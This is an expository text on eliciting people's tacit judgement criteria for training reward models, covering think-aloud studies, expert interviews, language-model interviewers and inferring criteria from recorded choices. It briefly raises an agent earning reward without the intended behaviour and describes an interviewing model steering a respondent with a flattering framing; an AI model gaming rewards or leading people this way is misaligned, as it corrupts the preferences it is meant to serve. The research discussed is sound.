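Coding by hand is slow, which has kept most think-aloud studies small. Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues automated the work in *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (2025). They recorded 640 people thinking aloud as they played the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers to make 24. Software transcribed the recordings and coded each one as a map of the combinations the player had tried. Its codes agreed moderately well with human coders'. Criteria for judgement would probably be harder to code automatically, because they are harder to recognise in a transcript than sums.

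### Whether speaking changes the judgement

*Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) is the largest test of Ericsson and Simon's prediction. It combines 94 comparisons between people who spoke during a task and people who did it silently, with nearly 3,500 participants in all. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on performance (r = −.03), but people who had to describe or explain their thoughts performed better than those who stayed silent. Every kind of speaking tended to slow people down.

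A developer who wants to reproduce the adviser's normal judgement doesn't want the interview to change it, even if asking for explanations improves the adviser's performance. Explanations don't always bring people closer to expert judgement either. In the jam experiment described earlier, giving reasons moved people's ratings away from those of the experts.

The meta-analysis covers tasks on which researchers could score performance. An adviser's preference between two answers cannot be scored in this way, so the result is only indirect evidence that thinking aloud does not change preferences. Effects in opposite directions can also produce an average near zero. Fox and Charness (2010), in *How to Gain Eleven IQ Points in Ten Minutes*, found that thinking aloud improved older adults' scores on Raven's Matrices, a visual reasoning test. Other researchers have reported that speaking hinders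 people on problems solved by sudden insight.

The elicitor can test whether thinking aloud changes the adviser's choices. The adviser judges 120 pairs silently. A week later, she judges 60 of them silently again and the other 60 while thinking aloud. If she reverses 8 choices in the silent group and 9 in the spoken group, speaking has made little difference. If she instead reverses 20 in the spoken group, the transcripts may describe a different way of judging from the one she normally uses.

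Describing something can also damage a person's memory of it. In 1990, Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery. Some then described the robber, while others listed American states and capitals. Those who described him were 25 percent worse at picking him out of a lineup, an effect known as verbal overshadowing.

Alogna and colleagues (2014), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the experiment in 31 laboratories, then ran a second round in 22 of them. People who wrote the description straight after the video were 4 percent less likely than the control group to identify the robber, and those who wrote it 20 minutes later were 16 percent less likely. Daniel Simons, who edited the replication, concludes in APS's *First-of-Its-Kind Registered Replication Report Examines Verbal Overshadowing Effect* that earlier studies had too few participants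 to detect the effect reliably or measure it precisely.

The replication could not show whether people recognised the robber less well or just became more cautious, because he was in every lineup. *The effects of verbal descriptions on performance in lineups and showups* (Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes, 2018) therefore also measured how often people picked an innocent person. People who wrote their description immediately could tell the robber from other people as well as the control group could, but those who wrote it after 20 minutes did worse. This may be because the longer people waited, the more their descriptions relied on generic features instead of distinctive ones. Another team also used a 20-minute delay but found only that people became more cautious, so the cause is still disputed.

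All these experiments tested memory for a face. The adviser has both answers in front of her, so verbal overshadowing is little reason for her to stay silent. It would be a bigger concern if an elicitor asked someone to describe a voice or a picture from memory and then judge new examples against it. It seems safer for that person to choose first, then describe the example while it is still present.

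### Reconstructing a difficult case

Most cases in a rating session are ordinary, and many competent people would judge them the same way. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, argue that expertise often appears only in rare cases that textbooks don't cover. Their interview method, the critical decision method, therefore starts from an unusual event that the expert handled.

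Gary Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco developed the critical decision method for the US Army while studying commanders at fires, according to Gary Klein's *Critical Decision Method*. It extends the critical incident technique, which John Flanagan described in 1954. Researchers using that technique asked pilots back from combat to recall one occasion when they had felt badly disoriented and describe what they had seen, heard or felt that caused it. Ericsson and Simon approved of asking about a specific event in this way because it leaves the theorising to the researcher.

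The interviewer goes over the same incident several times. With the housing adviser, the passes might go like this:

1. **Pick the incident.** The interviewer asks for a case in which her skill changed the outcome, and she tells the story without interruption. A man phoned about mould. A few minutes into the call, she asked whether his landlord had sent him any letters. He had an eviction notice, and the time for challenging it ran out the next day.
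2. **Build the timeline.** They put the events in order and mark the decision points, where she could have acted differently. The main one here is the moment when she stopped asking about mould.
3. **Probe the decision points.** The interviewer asks what she had noticed, what it reminded her of, what she expected to happen and what else she considered doing. She recalls that the man asked three times how long a complaint would take, although the mould had been there for a year.
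4. **Ask "what if".** Would she have asked about letters if he had mentioned timing only once? What would a trainee have done? She says that a trainee would have given him a correct answer about mould.

The interview has produced a criterion that never came up when the expert compared answers: a good answer checks for a deadline that the tenant has not mentioned. The developer can now test this by writing messages from tenants with and without the same signs of urgency, and seeing whether she prefers answers that ask about letters only when the signs are there.

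This test is needed because the adviser knows how the story ended. She may have noticed the man's repeated question during the call, or it may have become important only after he mentioned the notice. The method also favours memorable incidents, so it can suggest criteria but provides little evidence of how much weight each deserves in everyday cases.

Choosing an expert is difficult. Klein and MacGregor warn that the most experienced people may be too busy, that the best ones may dislike talking about their work, and that rank in an organisation is a poor measure of skill. They suggest treating one person as more expert than another if she responds to all the factors the other responds to and also recognises factors or exceptions the other would miss.

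The best-known result of the method comes from neonatal intensive care. Experienced nurses there sometimes notice that a premature baby has an infection before laboratory tests confirm it, but have trouble saying how. In a 1993 study, Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter interviewed such nurses about babies they had cared for. More than a third of the cues the nurses described were missing from the medical and training literature of the time. Interviews about specific cases can therefore bring out criteria that experts have not written down. Only patient records could establish whether every cue was a good sign of infection.

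*A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses Patient Assessment Skills* (Miletello, 1995) examines how nurses detect necrotising enterocolitis, a bowel disease that kills 20 to 40 percent of the babies who get it. The early signs are subtle and easy to mistake for an underdeveloped digestive system. Nurses have to watch for cues that mean little separately but suggest trouble when they occur together.

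As with the contact lens rules, a plain weighted sum isn't enough, but we can add a term for the combination:

r = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₁₂x₁x₂

Here x₁ and x₂ are 1 if a cue is present and 0 if it is absent. If w₁ and w₂ are near zero and w₁₂ is large, the score barely changes unless both cues are present. The adviser's case has the same form. A man who keeps asking about timing may just be impatient, and people often report old mould, so neither cue alone should change the score much. With 20 cues, there are 190 possible pairs, too many to estimate from a few hundred choices. The developer can use an interview to choose which few to include.

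Much of the evidence on this method comes from studies of nurses. The review *The Critical Decision Method in Uncovering the Cognitive Work of Nursing* found eight studies, five of which examined the cues and factors nurses use, for instance to predict aggression in patients with brain injuries or recognise an approaching cardiac arrest.

### Interviews about set cases

The elicitor can also interview people about cases prepared in advance. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 people about who should receive a kidney and why. Participants weighed the same facts about patients differently, and many simplified the task with rules of thumb. Some were unsure of their decisions, for example because the description left out information they wanted. A few changed their minds while explaining their choices.

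These interviews supply information that choices alone do not. A weighted sum of features may predict a person's choices even if that person actually decides on a single fact. An unsure person and a confident one may both pick patient A, and the training data will contain the same label for both. If the interviewer records their confidence, the developer can train the reward model to give the unsure person's choice a probability closer to one half. Twenty interviews are enough to show that people reason in these different ways, but too few to show how common each way is.

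### Steps that experts leave out

Experts also omit a great deal when they describe procedures they know well. In a 2014 study, Maura Sullivan and colleagues filmed three surgeons teaching an emergency operation to open an airway through the neck. The surgeons left out 71 percent of the relevant clinical knowledge, 51 percent of the actions and 73 percent of the decisions. In later interviews, surgeons described an average of 44 percent of the steps unprompted and 66 percent once the interviewer probed.

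Sullivan and colleagues compared what the three teachers said with a list of 46 steps, compiled from interviews with the same teachers and three other surgeons. The list leaves out any step that none of the six mentioned, so the true rate of omission could be higher. But a surgeon can show a movement without describing it, so the students may have learnt more than is in the transcripts.

Interviewing several experts should reveal more steps than interviewing one. If each expert independently mentions 44 percent of the steps, three will together mention about 82 percent (1 − 0.56³). The real figure is probably lower, because practice tends to make the same steps automatic for everyone. A criterion that all the experts apply without thinking may therefore not come up in any interview, and the interviewer may find it only by showing them an answer that violates it.

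### Dialogues between two specialists

*BC Protocol* (Zou and Xu, 2026) proposes pairing the expert with a skilled questioner to recover steps like these for training language models. The questioner should know enough to follow the expert but not so much that both take the same things for granted. The two talk as equals, without a script. Zou and Xu chose speech over writing because experts tend to edit out their doubts and wrong turns when they write.

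The questioner mainly asks counterfactual questions about things the expert has assumed but not said. For instance, an adviser may object to a tenant withholding rent because the tenant could end up in arrears. The questioner can test whether the adviser is assuming that the tenant would spend the money by asking, "If she put the rent aside in a separate account, would you still object?" The questioner decides when to stop, because an expert would stop once the judgement seemed obvious, which is where unstated steps are likely. The questioner stops when more questions would produce only justifications.

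Bo Zou and Chao Xu tested the method on themselves, with Zou as the questioner and Xu as the expert on detective and mystery fiction. They produced 20 samples of reasoning from about three hours of dialogue, and Xu wrote another 20 alone on the same topics. Three language models, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored each sample from 1 to 5 with no information about how it was made.

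| Quality | Dialogue | Written alone |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness of the reasoning | 2.91 | 2.63 |
| Unstated premises put into words | 2.85 | 2.88 |
| Naturalness of the reasoning process | 4.80 | 1.30 |
| Information density | 3.02 | 4.07 |
| Counterfactual questions explored | 1.50 | 1.20 |

Only the differences in naturalness and information density were statistically significant. Zou and Xu consider the naturalness result their most definitive finding, but the scoring instructions defined naturalness as signs of trial and error, hesitation and self-correction. These are common in speech and were deliberately kept when the transcripts were edited. The dialogues would probably have scored higher on this measure even if they had revealed nothing new about Xu's judgement.

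The score for unstated premises bears most directly on tacit criteria, and the dialogues had no advantage on it. Zou and Xu suggest that the judges may have counted a dense technical term as a premise put into words, that Xu explains himself unusually well on his own, or that the questioner needs training. Any of these could be true, but the experiment gives no evidence that the dialogues brought out more tacit knowledge.

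The design also changed two things at once, since Xu spoke with a questioner in one condition and wrote alone in the other. A third set of samples, in which he spoke alone, would have separated the two effects. The reported agreement between the judges on naturalness is also oddly close to zero (−0.06 on a scale where 1 is perfect). Zou and Xu attribute this to the lack of variation within each group. But all three judges gave high scores to one group and low scores to the other, so agreement across the 40 samples should have been high. Zou and Xu may have calculated it separately for each group, or made a mistake.

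### Training to reason and training to judge

Zou and Xu want to train language models to reason like an expert, which is not the same as training a reward model. The adviser's session could supply data for either. To train reasoning, a developer would use her transcript as the text to imitate, with the loss

−Σ log P(next word | all the words before it)

The loss is high wherever the model gives a low probability to the expert's next word, whether it is a meaningful term like "arrears" or a filler like "um". To train a reward model, the developer would use only her choice of A over B, with the usual loss for pairwise comparisons. Her words can still contribute, for instance if the codes are used as features.

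A model can learn the first task without the second. Trained on her transcripts, it might talk about arrears as she does and still recommend answers she would reject. It may also learn the form of the data more readily than the content. In preliminary work, Zou and Xu trained small models on about a hundred samples of dialogue and found that the models kept producing dialogue even when the prompt asked for ordinary prose.

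Records of experts' reasoning often lack the comparisons needed to train a reward model. An expert may explain at length why a plot twist works without comparing it with another twist. The interviewer could easily fix this by asking the expert, after each explanation, for a version they would have rejected. The two versions then form a pair for the reward model, and the explanation suggests which difference mattered.

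Some developers may use the recordings for retrieval instead of training. *Expert Mind* (Cervera, 2026) proposes a system that would record interviews and think-aloud sessions with energy company engineers before they retire. A language model would extract their decision criteria, warning signs and other knowledge from the transcripts, and the engineers would check each item. When a colleague asked a question, the system would look up relevant items and use them to write an answer. Cervera has no results yet, but he forecasts 78 to 85 percent accuracy on factual claims, based on other systems.

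Neither Zou and Xu nor Cervera trained a reward model on what experts said, so their work doesn't show whether doing so improves accuracy. A fair test would hold the expert's time constant. If the adviser needs three minutes to judge a pair aloud and one minute to judge it silently, 50 spoken judgements take as long as 150 silent ones. The developer could train one reward model on the 50 choices and the criteria coded from her speech, and another on the 150 choices alone, then compare how well they predict her silent choices on new pairs.

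## Interviews conducted by language models

A human interviewer can question only one person at a time, and someone then has to turn the transcript into criteria. Language models can interview thousands of people at once and turn the transcripts into criteria. A model can also use a transcript to estimate how the person interviewed would judge new cases.

Take a teacher who wants a chatbot to comment on her pupils' essays as she would. The interview runs in a loop:

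1. The interviewing model receives a description of the task and everything said so far, and writes a question, such as "If a paragraph has many mistakes, which do you mention first?"
2. The teacher answers in her own words.
3. The program adds the question and answer to the transcript and returns to step 1, until the time runs out or no useful questions remain.
4. A predictor, which is usually also a language model, reads the transcript and a new comment on an essay, and estimates the probability that the teacher would approve of the comment.

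The predictor serves as a reward model, although nobody has trained it on the teacher's choices. It relies only on the text of the interview. If neither she nor the interviewer states a criterion, it can affect the predictions only through examples she judged during the interview.

### GATE

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, named this approach generative active task elicitation, or GATE. They define a good interview as one that makes the following sum as small as possible, averaged over people:

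α × C(s) + β × A(f, f̂(s))

Here, s is the transcript, C(s) is the time and effort the person spent, f is the person's own judgement and f̂(s) is the predictor's. A measures the gap between the two judgements, and α and β weight effort and accuracy. Suppose the average gap is 0.30 after a five-minute interview and 0.26 after a ten-minute one. If α is 0.01 per minute and β is 1, the short interview scores 0.35 and the long one 0.36. Lower scores are better, so the extra five minutes are not worth the teacher's time. If β is 2, the scores are 0.65 and 0.62, and the longer interview is better.

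Li and colleagues did not have a program minimise this sum. They gave everyone five minutes and compared the accuracy of the predictions. They prompted GPT-4 to ask one of three kinds of question:

- Examples to judge, such as an invented article on yoga and mental health, with the question of whether the person would want to read it.
- Yes-or-no questions, such as "Do you enjoy reading articles about health and wellness?"
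- Open questions, such as which hobbies the person enjoys and why.

The 388 participants each used one method in one of three domains: which online articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings of characters look like email addresses. In every domain, a comparison group wrote a paragraph describing their preferences. For articles, two more groups labelled real news items, which a program picked either at random or to cover a range of subjects. Everyone then answered yes or no to a set of test cases, and GPT-4 predicted their answers. If it gave "yes" a probability of 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they said no. The researchers measured how much each minute of elicitation raised this score above GPT-4's score with no information about the person.

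For articles and for stealing bread, all three kinds of question (open questions, yes-or-no questions and invented examples) gave significantly better predictions than no interview. For email addresses, only the invented examples did. The interviews beat the written paragraphs in six of ten comparisons by the end, and in seven of ten when speed also counted. (Li and colleagues don't explain the tenth comparison, since three kinds of question in three domains should make nine.) Yes-or-no questions beat the paragraphs in every domain, but none of the interviews' advantages over the paragraphs was statistically significant for stealing bread. For articles, the interviews also beat both ways of labelling news items, and open questions did best. The improvements were smaller and less certain on a second measure, which ignores how confident the predictions are.

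The study had only 19 to 31 people per method in each domain, so it could easily have missed modest differences. It still suggests that answering a model's questions for five minutes is at least as useful as writing a description, and participants found answering questions no more demanding.

People also leave a lot out of their written paragraphs. Participants who wrote about their taste in articles rated how well they had covered it at 5.3 out of 7 before seeing the test cases and 3.9 afterwards. For views on stealing bread, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". For email addresses, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the paragraphs than with no information, though this may be chance. An interviewer that presents an awkward example can catch such an omission while the person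 is still there to explain it.

### Suggesting reasons to the respondent

GATE's interviewer asks questions but doesn't tell people what it thinks their criteria are. Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, built a system that does. It is called Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment, and its purpose is to turn one person's idea of a value, such as respect, into a reward model. They tested it on a simple simulated farm, where four agents each own an orchard and can pick apples or collect garbage. The user judges whether one of these agents behaves respectfully. The procedure has six steps:

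1. The program collects more than 1,000 trajectories, which are records of what the agent did over a series of moves. It sorts them into groups by similarity and takes the most typical one from each group, so that the user sees varied behaviour.
2. The user says in one to three sentences whether the agent was respectful in each trajectory, and why.
3. A language model reads these explanations with a text version of the trajectories. It suggests the reason behind the user's judgements, for example that the agent should stay in its own orchard. It also offers alternatives, such as whether the agent steals apples or helps to pick up garbage.
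4. The user says whether the suggested reason is right and whether the alternatives matter. Users who change their minds can explain the first trajectories again.
5. A language model reads the whole conversation and labels a second set of trajectories. The program finds the one the model is least sure about and asks the user to explain it. It repeats this until the model is sure enough about every trajectory.
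6. The same model, with the complete conversation in its prompt, becomes the reward model. It gives a reward of 1 if "respectful" is a more probable label than "disrespectful", and 0 otherwise.

The measure of uncertainty in step 5 is

U = 1 − |p(respectful) − p(disrespectful)|

The program would ask about a trajectory with probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48, where U is 0.96, before one with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, where U is 0.02.

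*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) reports two studies. In the first, 21 people defined respect on the farm. In the second, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Each person talked with the system and then labelled 50 new cases. The researchers used 20 of these to test every method and the other 30 to train ordinary neural networks for comparison.

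| Method | Respect: balanced accuracy (%) | Self-driving car: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, with suggested reasons | 68 | 65 |
| Language model, without suggested reasons | 59 | 53 |
| Network trained on one person's 30 labels | 59 | 79 |
| Network trained on everyone's labels | 48 | 77 |

Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on respectful and on disrespectful cases, so guessing would score 50 percent. The network trained on everyone's labels did no better than guessing, even with 630 labels. People seem to have meant different things by "respect". One participant considered only whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, while three others each used seven criteria. Some criteria depended on the order of events, such as collecting garbage before picking apples, or on whether another agent had trespassed first.

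Both versions of the work attribute the gains of 9 and 12 percentage points over the simpler language model to the suggested reasons. According to the published version, the simpler model lacks only the reflective dialogue. But according to the preprint, it uses only the explanations people gave before they saw any suggestions, so it also lacks the later examples from step 5. If the preprint is right, those examples may account for part of the gains.

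Blair and colleagues also describe their method as more sample-efficient, since it needed four examples per person in the first study and six in the second, but it did not save participants time. The conversation about the car took 18 minutes on average. Labelling all 50 cases took 12 minutes, so the 30 used for training took about seven, and a network trained on them was 14 points more accurate. That network had the advantage of receiving each dilemma as a list of 26 numbers. A network given pictures instead reached only 67 percent on one person's labels. The conversation seems the better use of time when nobody has yet identified the relevant features, as was the case for respect on the farm.

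The language models in these studies are several generations old, and a newer one might predict better from the same conversation. The researchers did not train an agent on any of the reward models, so we don't know whether an agent would find ways to earn the reward without being respectful.

### Choosing the next question

GATE prompts the interviewing model to write the most informative question but does not calculate how informative that question is. The measure U is calculated, but like volume removal, it does not account for how unsure the respondent would be of her answer, so it can select questions she could answer only by guessing. Expected information gain avoids this problem.

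A language model could help calculate the gain. The elicitor would ask it for, say, ten accounts of the teacher's criteria that fit the transcript so far, then ask it to estimate how she would answer each possible question under each account. The best question is one for which the model confidently predicts different answers under different accounts.

Open questions are harder to evaluate in advance, because the answer could be anything. One solution is to simulate some answers. Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang (2026), in *SparkMe*, use this approach for research interviews, in which the interviewer has a list of topics but can also follow up unexpected remarks. They score an interview as

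U = αC − βL + γE

Here U is the usefulness of the interview, not uncertainty. C is how thoroughly the interview covers the planned topics, L is its length, and E is how thoroughly it covers relevant, unplanned topics that the respondent raised. In the evaluation, α is 1/48, β is 1/72 and γ is 1/24, and the length penalty starts after the tenth question. Each later question therefore offsets its penalty if it covers two-thirds of a planned topic or one-third of an unplanned one.

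One part of SparkMe asks the questions, another takes notes, and a third plans ahead. After every second answer, the planning part simulates three possible continuations of the conversation, each three questions long, and scores them with a formula of the same form. It then recommends the most promising direction to the part that asks the questions. Simulating longer continuations made little difference.

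Anugraha and colleagues first tested SparkMe on 200 simulated workers. Language models answered its questions about AI at work, using profiles based on real survey responses. SparkMe covered an average of 97.7 percent of the 48 planned topics, compared with 93.0 percent for the best of four older systems. When the researchers used a different language model for both the interviewer and the workers, three of the older systems covered slightly more than SparkMe, but SparkMe still had the highest overall score.

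Seventy people from seven professions then took part in an interview, half with SparkMe and half with MimiTalk, the strongest of the older systems. On a five-point scale, SparkMe's respondents gave higher ratings for coverage (4.37 against 3.14), depth (4.06 against 3.09) and adapting to their answers (4.09 against 3.49). Ratings for clarity and comfort did not differ significantly. People in the same professions rated the unexpected topics from SparkMe's interviews as highly relevant (4.14) but only moderately surprising (2.62). An automatic procedure found no such topics in MimiTalk's interviews.

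An unexpected topic is valuable to someone building a reward model because it may be a criterion they did not know to ask about. But thorough coverage does not guarantee accurate predictions, since a teacher could discuss all 48 topics in detail and still judge comments by some other criterion. Anugraha and colleagues showed that planning can improve a conversation, but they did not use the transcripts to predict anyone's judgements, so whether planning improves a reward model remains untested in their study.

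### From positions to values

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) proposes an interview method for finding the values behind people's criteria. The interviewer starts with a position the person holds and traces it to what they pay attention to when they choose.

The teacher might say that the chatbot should never rewrite a pupil's sentence. If asked what she looks for when deciding how much help to give, she might describe signs that the pupil has half noticed the problem and could fix it alone. A colleague who thinks the chatbot should always show the corrected sentence may look for the same signs, but teach pupils who seldom show them. The two teachers agree about what matters, but a chatbot given only their rules would have to choose between them.

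The method records each value on a card and links the cards in a moral graph. Each link connects two cards and marks one as wiser in a given context. For example, teachers might judge that when a pupil is about to give up, it is wiser to attend to whether the pupil will try again tomorrow than to whether they can find the mistake alone. The links compare values, so they can't train a reward model directly, and someone still has to decide which comments on an essay serve the wiser value.

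Participants overwhelmingly endorsed their cards and said that they understood better what was important to them afterwards. The researchers present this as evidence that the process is legitimate. It is weaker evidence that the cards are accurate, because the choice-blindness experiment showed that people also defend choices they never made. An articulate model can write a card that almost anyone would be pleased to accept. A harder test would be to ask colleagues who know the teacher's comments to pick out her card from other teachers' cards.

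### When the interviewer supplies the criterion

Like a repertory grid, an interview can create the criteria it records, and the risk is greater when the interviewer suggests them.

There is good evidence that suggestions can change what people say. In interviews reported in the preprint by Blair and colleagues, several participants said the system's suggested reasons and alternatives led them to revise or clarify their definition of respect. The suggestions narrowed what two of them considered, while two others began to think about respect in new ways. Seven of the 21 participants went back and re-explained the first trajectories. At least one participant was unmoved by the alternatives.

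The accuracy figures, including the 9-point gain, don't show whether the system uncovered people's criteria or introduced new ones, because people labelled the test cases after the conversation. If the system persuades someone that respectful agents collect garbage, that person may label the test cases accordingly, and the reward model will then predict those labels well.

Li and colleagues looked for this kind of influence by comparing the test answers of people whom GPT-4 had interviewed with those of people who had only written a paragraph. The proportion answering yes to each question was similar in the two groups, so the interviews did not push everyone in one direction. But the interviewer asked each person different questions, and it could have made one person more tolerant of stealing bread and another less tolerant without changing the proportions. Li and colleagues also did not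 record anyone's judgements before the interview.

An interviewer can also ask leading questions without proposing a reason, for instance by praising an answer or assuming something the respondent has not said. Anugraha and colleagues had a language model rate how leading the questions were in interviews with their 70 respondents. It put only two of SparkMe's questions and three of MimiTalk's in the worst category. The average scores were 2.96 and 2.97 out of 3, but the researchers had merged the top three of five categories, so the ratings could not distinguish a neutral question from a mildly leading one.

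Five specialists in qualitative or user research read 20 of the transcripts without knowing which system had conducted them. They rated SparkMe higher for probing and for building on people's answers, but gave it 3.75 out of 5 for leaving people free to frame their own answers, compared with 4.20 for MimiTalk. With so few transcripts, this difference could be due to chance, but the experts' written comments are consistent with it. They described some of SparkMe's questions as long, in several parts and heavily framed.

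One of SparkMe's conversations with a simulated lawyer shows how this can happen. SparkMe's planner generated a continuation in which the lawyer says he uses AI to stress-test his own assumptions. SparkMe then suggests to the lawyer that they think of AI as "a kind of 'stress test'" for his reasoning, and asks how he would use it. The lawyer answers that he treats AI as "a deliberate stress test for my own reasoning". A researcher who read only the answer would probably record this as the lawyer's own idea. A person might have resisted the phrase more than a language model did, but many people would accept a flattering description of how they work.

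### Plausible reasons that explain nothing

A suggested reason does most harm when it is wrong but easy to agree with, and language models seem to produce many reasons like this. Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026), in *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, collected 29 tests in which organisations had asked a total of 2,073 people to choose between designs, mostly for websites and apps. They gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 the same designs and questions and told them to answer as those people would.

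GPT-4.1's most popular choice matched people's in 53 percent of tasks and GPT-5.2's in 65 percent, but GPT-5.2 was not significantly better overall. The models' reasons matched people's less closely than their choices did. They often cited general qualities such as clarity, or the visibility of buttons that were the same in every design. Some described a purpose the design did not have. People more often compared the designs, and they mentioned feelings and dislikes, such as not wanting to share certain information. None of the models' reasons explicitly expressed dislike of all the options. The reasons differed from people's even in tasks where the choices agreed, so a model that predicts a choice correctly may still be wrong about the reason.

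All three researchers work for UXtweak, which runs a platform for testing designs with real people and so would benefit from showing that simulated people are inadequate. The study also tested models that imitated respondents, whereas an interviewer can use the respondent's own words. Still, an interviewer that suggests a reason for the teacher's choice must similarly guess what a person thinks. If it says she seems to value clear and encouraging comments, she will probably agree, whichever comments she chose.

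The results are also a reason to be cautious about tests on simulated respondents, such as SparkMe's 200 workers. When Li and colleagues simulated people, the simulations predicted fairly well which methods would work best for articles and email addresses, but not for the ethics of stealing bread, where personal criteria probably matter most.

### Checks on the interviewer

The simplest precaution is for the interviewer to suggest reasons only after the teacher has nothing more to add. The teacher would first judge some comments and explain her judgements in answer to open questions. The program should record who mentioned each criterion first, so that the developer can build one predictor from the teacher's own criteria and another that also includes the suggested ones. If the second is no better at predicting her judgements of new comments, the developer can drop the suggested criteria.

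The program can also test each suggested reason against the examples before showing it to anyone. If the teacher chose comment A over comment B, "it is encouraging" is a possible reason only if A is more encouraging than B. Someone other than the interviewing model should judge this without knowing which comment she chose. This check would remove reasons like the praise for identical buttons.

Neither check shows whether an interview changed the teacher's mind, because that requires judgements from before the interview. The developer could have the teacher compare 60 pairs of comments a week before the interview and another 60 afterwards, then test how well the predictor matches each set of choices. If it matches 78 percent of the later choices but only 64 percent of the earlier ones, her criteria have probably changed. Similar rates, such as 78 and 77 percent, would mean that the interview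 elicited criteria she was already using. The developer could also have a second group of teachers make the same comparisons without an interview, to measure how much people's choices drift in a week anyway.

With many respondents, the developer can measure the effect of a single suggestion by making it to a random subset of them. Suppose the interviewer asks 50 randomly chosen teachers whether comments should open with praise and doesn't raise the subject with another 50. If 30 of the first group then list praise as a criterion, compared with 10 of the second, the question led about 20 more teachers to list it, either by reminding them of a criterion or by persuading them to adopt one. The teachers' choices before the interview can help show which. If the first group already tended to choose comments that opened with praise, and this tendency was too strong to come only from the 10 or so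 who would have listed praise anyway, the question probably brought out a tacit criterion. If they showed no such tendency, the interviewer has most likely recorded its own suggestion.

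## Finding the criteria behind recorded choices

Sometimes people's choices have been recorded, but nobody can ask them for their reasons. Suppose a cookery website has 5,000 records of readers choosing between two answers from its chatbot. The readers were anonymous, so the site can't ask why they chose as they did, but it can search for written criteria that would have predicted their choices.

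Unlike an interview, inferring criteria from recorded choices doesn't require readers to give reasons, so they can't invent them. But a program now supplies the criteria, and some of these may accurately predict choices they didn't influence.

### Asking a language model to propose criteria

A constitution, in AI research, is a list of principles that a language model follows when it judges outputs. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, start from the judgements and look for the constitution c that gives the highest

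agreement(p_o, p_M(c)), with at most n principles in c

Here p_o stands for people's original choices and p_M(c) for the choices that language model M makes when it follows c. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two are the same. The search has five steps:

1. A language model sees one pair at a time, along with the person's choice, and proposes several principles that might explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
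2. A program groups principles with similar meanings.
3. It keeps one principle from each group, picked at random, to remove duplicates.
4. The language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs and reports whether it favours the first text, the second or neither. The program compares these votes with the actual choices.
5. The program discards principles that don't help and those relevant to less than 10 percent of the pairs. It ranks the rest by the number of correct votes minus the number of incorrect ones, and keeps the top n.

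When Findeis and colleagues left out the testing and filtering, performance dropped on every dataset they tried, so many of the proposed principles were evidently useless. The ranking favours broad principles. On the cookery site, a principle that is right on 1,300 pairs and wrong on 700 scores 600. One that is right on 450 and wrong on 50 scores 400, though it is far more accurate when it applies.

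The main test used AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs, each judged by four people. GPT-4o wrote a constitution from 65 pairs and applied it to 65 others. It predicted the majority's choices about as well with the constitution as without one, because it already shared most of those preferences. Findeis and colleagues then reversed all the labels. With a constitution, GPT-4o agreed with 66 percent of the reversed choices, compared with 27 percent without one. The method can therefore recover preferences that the language model doesn't share, at least artificial ones. The cookery site should also measure how well the model predicts readers' choices without any criteria, since only the improvement over that figure is evidence for the criteria.

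The method also finds preferences that few people would admit to. It produced 400 candidate principles from 1,000 pairs. The researchers then tested the suspicious ones on about 13,000 pairs. "Select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" predicted 57 percent of the relevant choices on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from anonymous models. A principle favouring numbered lists predicted 62 percent there and 73 percent on AlpacaEval.

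Many companies have ratings or thumbs up and down instead of pairwise comparisons. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for such feedback. By default, a language model generates 17 ways of scoring an output, most of them single criteria or rubrics. The system adds these to a library of 48 existing metrics, selects the 30 that seem most relevant to the task, and scores the rated outputs on each. It then uses regression to select and weight five of them.

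The regression is partial least squares, which finds the weights w (scaled so that their squares add up to 1) that maximise

cov(Xw, y)²

X holds the standardised scores and y the human ratings. In the simplest version, which Ryan and colleagues describe, each metric's weight is proportional to its own correlation with the ratings. This keeps the weights fairly stable when there are few ratings, but it doesn't separate the effects of correlated metrics. If readers like exact quantities, and answers with exact quantities tend to be long, length gets a weight too.

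Ryan and colleagues measured success with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and 0 when they are unrelated. With Qwen3-32B as the language model, AutoMetrics did better than every alternative on all five tasks, though some of the differences were small. Its tau ranged from 0.145 for suggested code edits to 0.382 for product descriptions. Asking the same model to judge outputs directly gave 0.025 and 0.272 on those two tasks. But with GPT-4o-mini, AutoMetrics scored −0.03 on travel plans, while direct judging scored 0.20. Results stopped improving after about 80 ratings.

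The system deletes any generated metric with a negative weight because the metrics are meant to measure good qualities. This removes some accidental correlations, but it would also remove real preferences that nobody expected. For example, the model might generate the metric "encourages the cook" when readers actually dislike encouragement. Anyone looking for tacit criteria should examine these metrics before discarding them.

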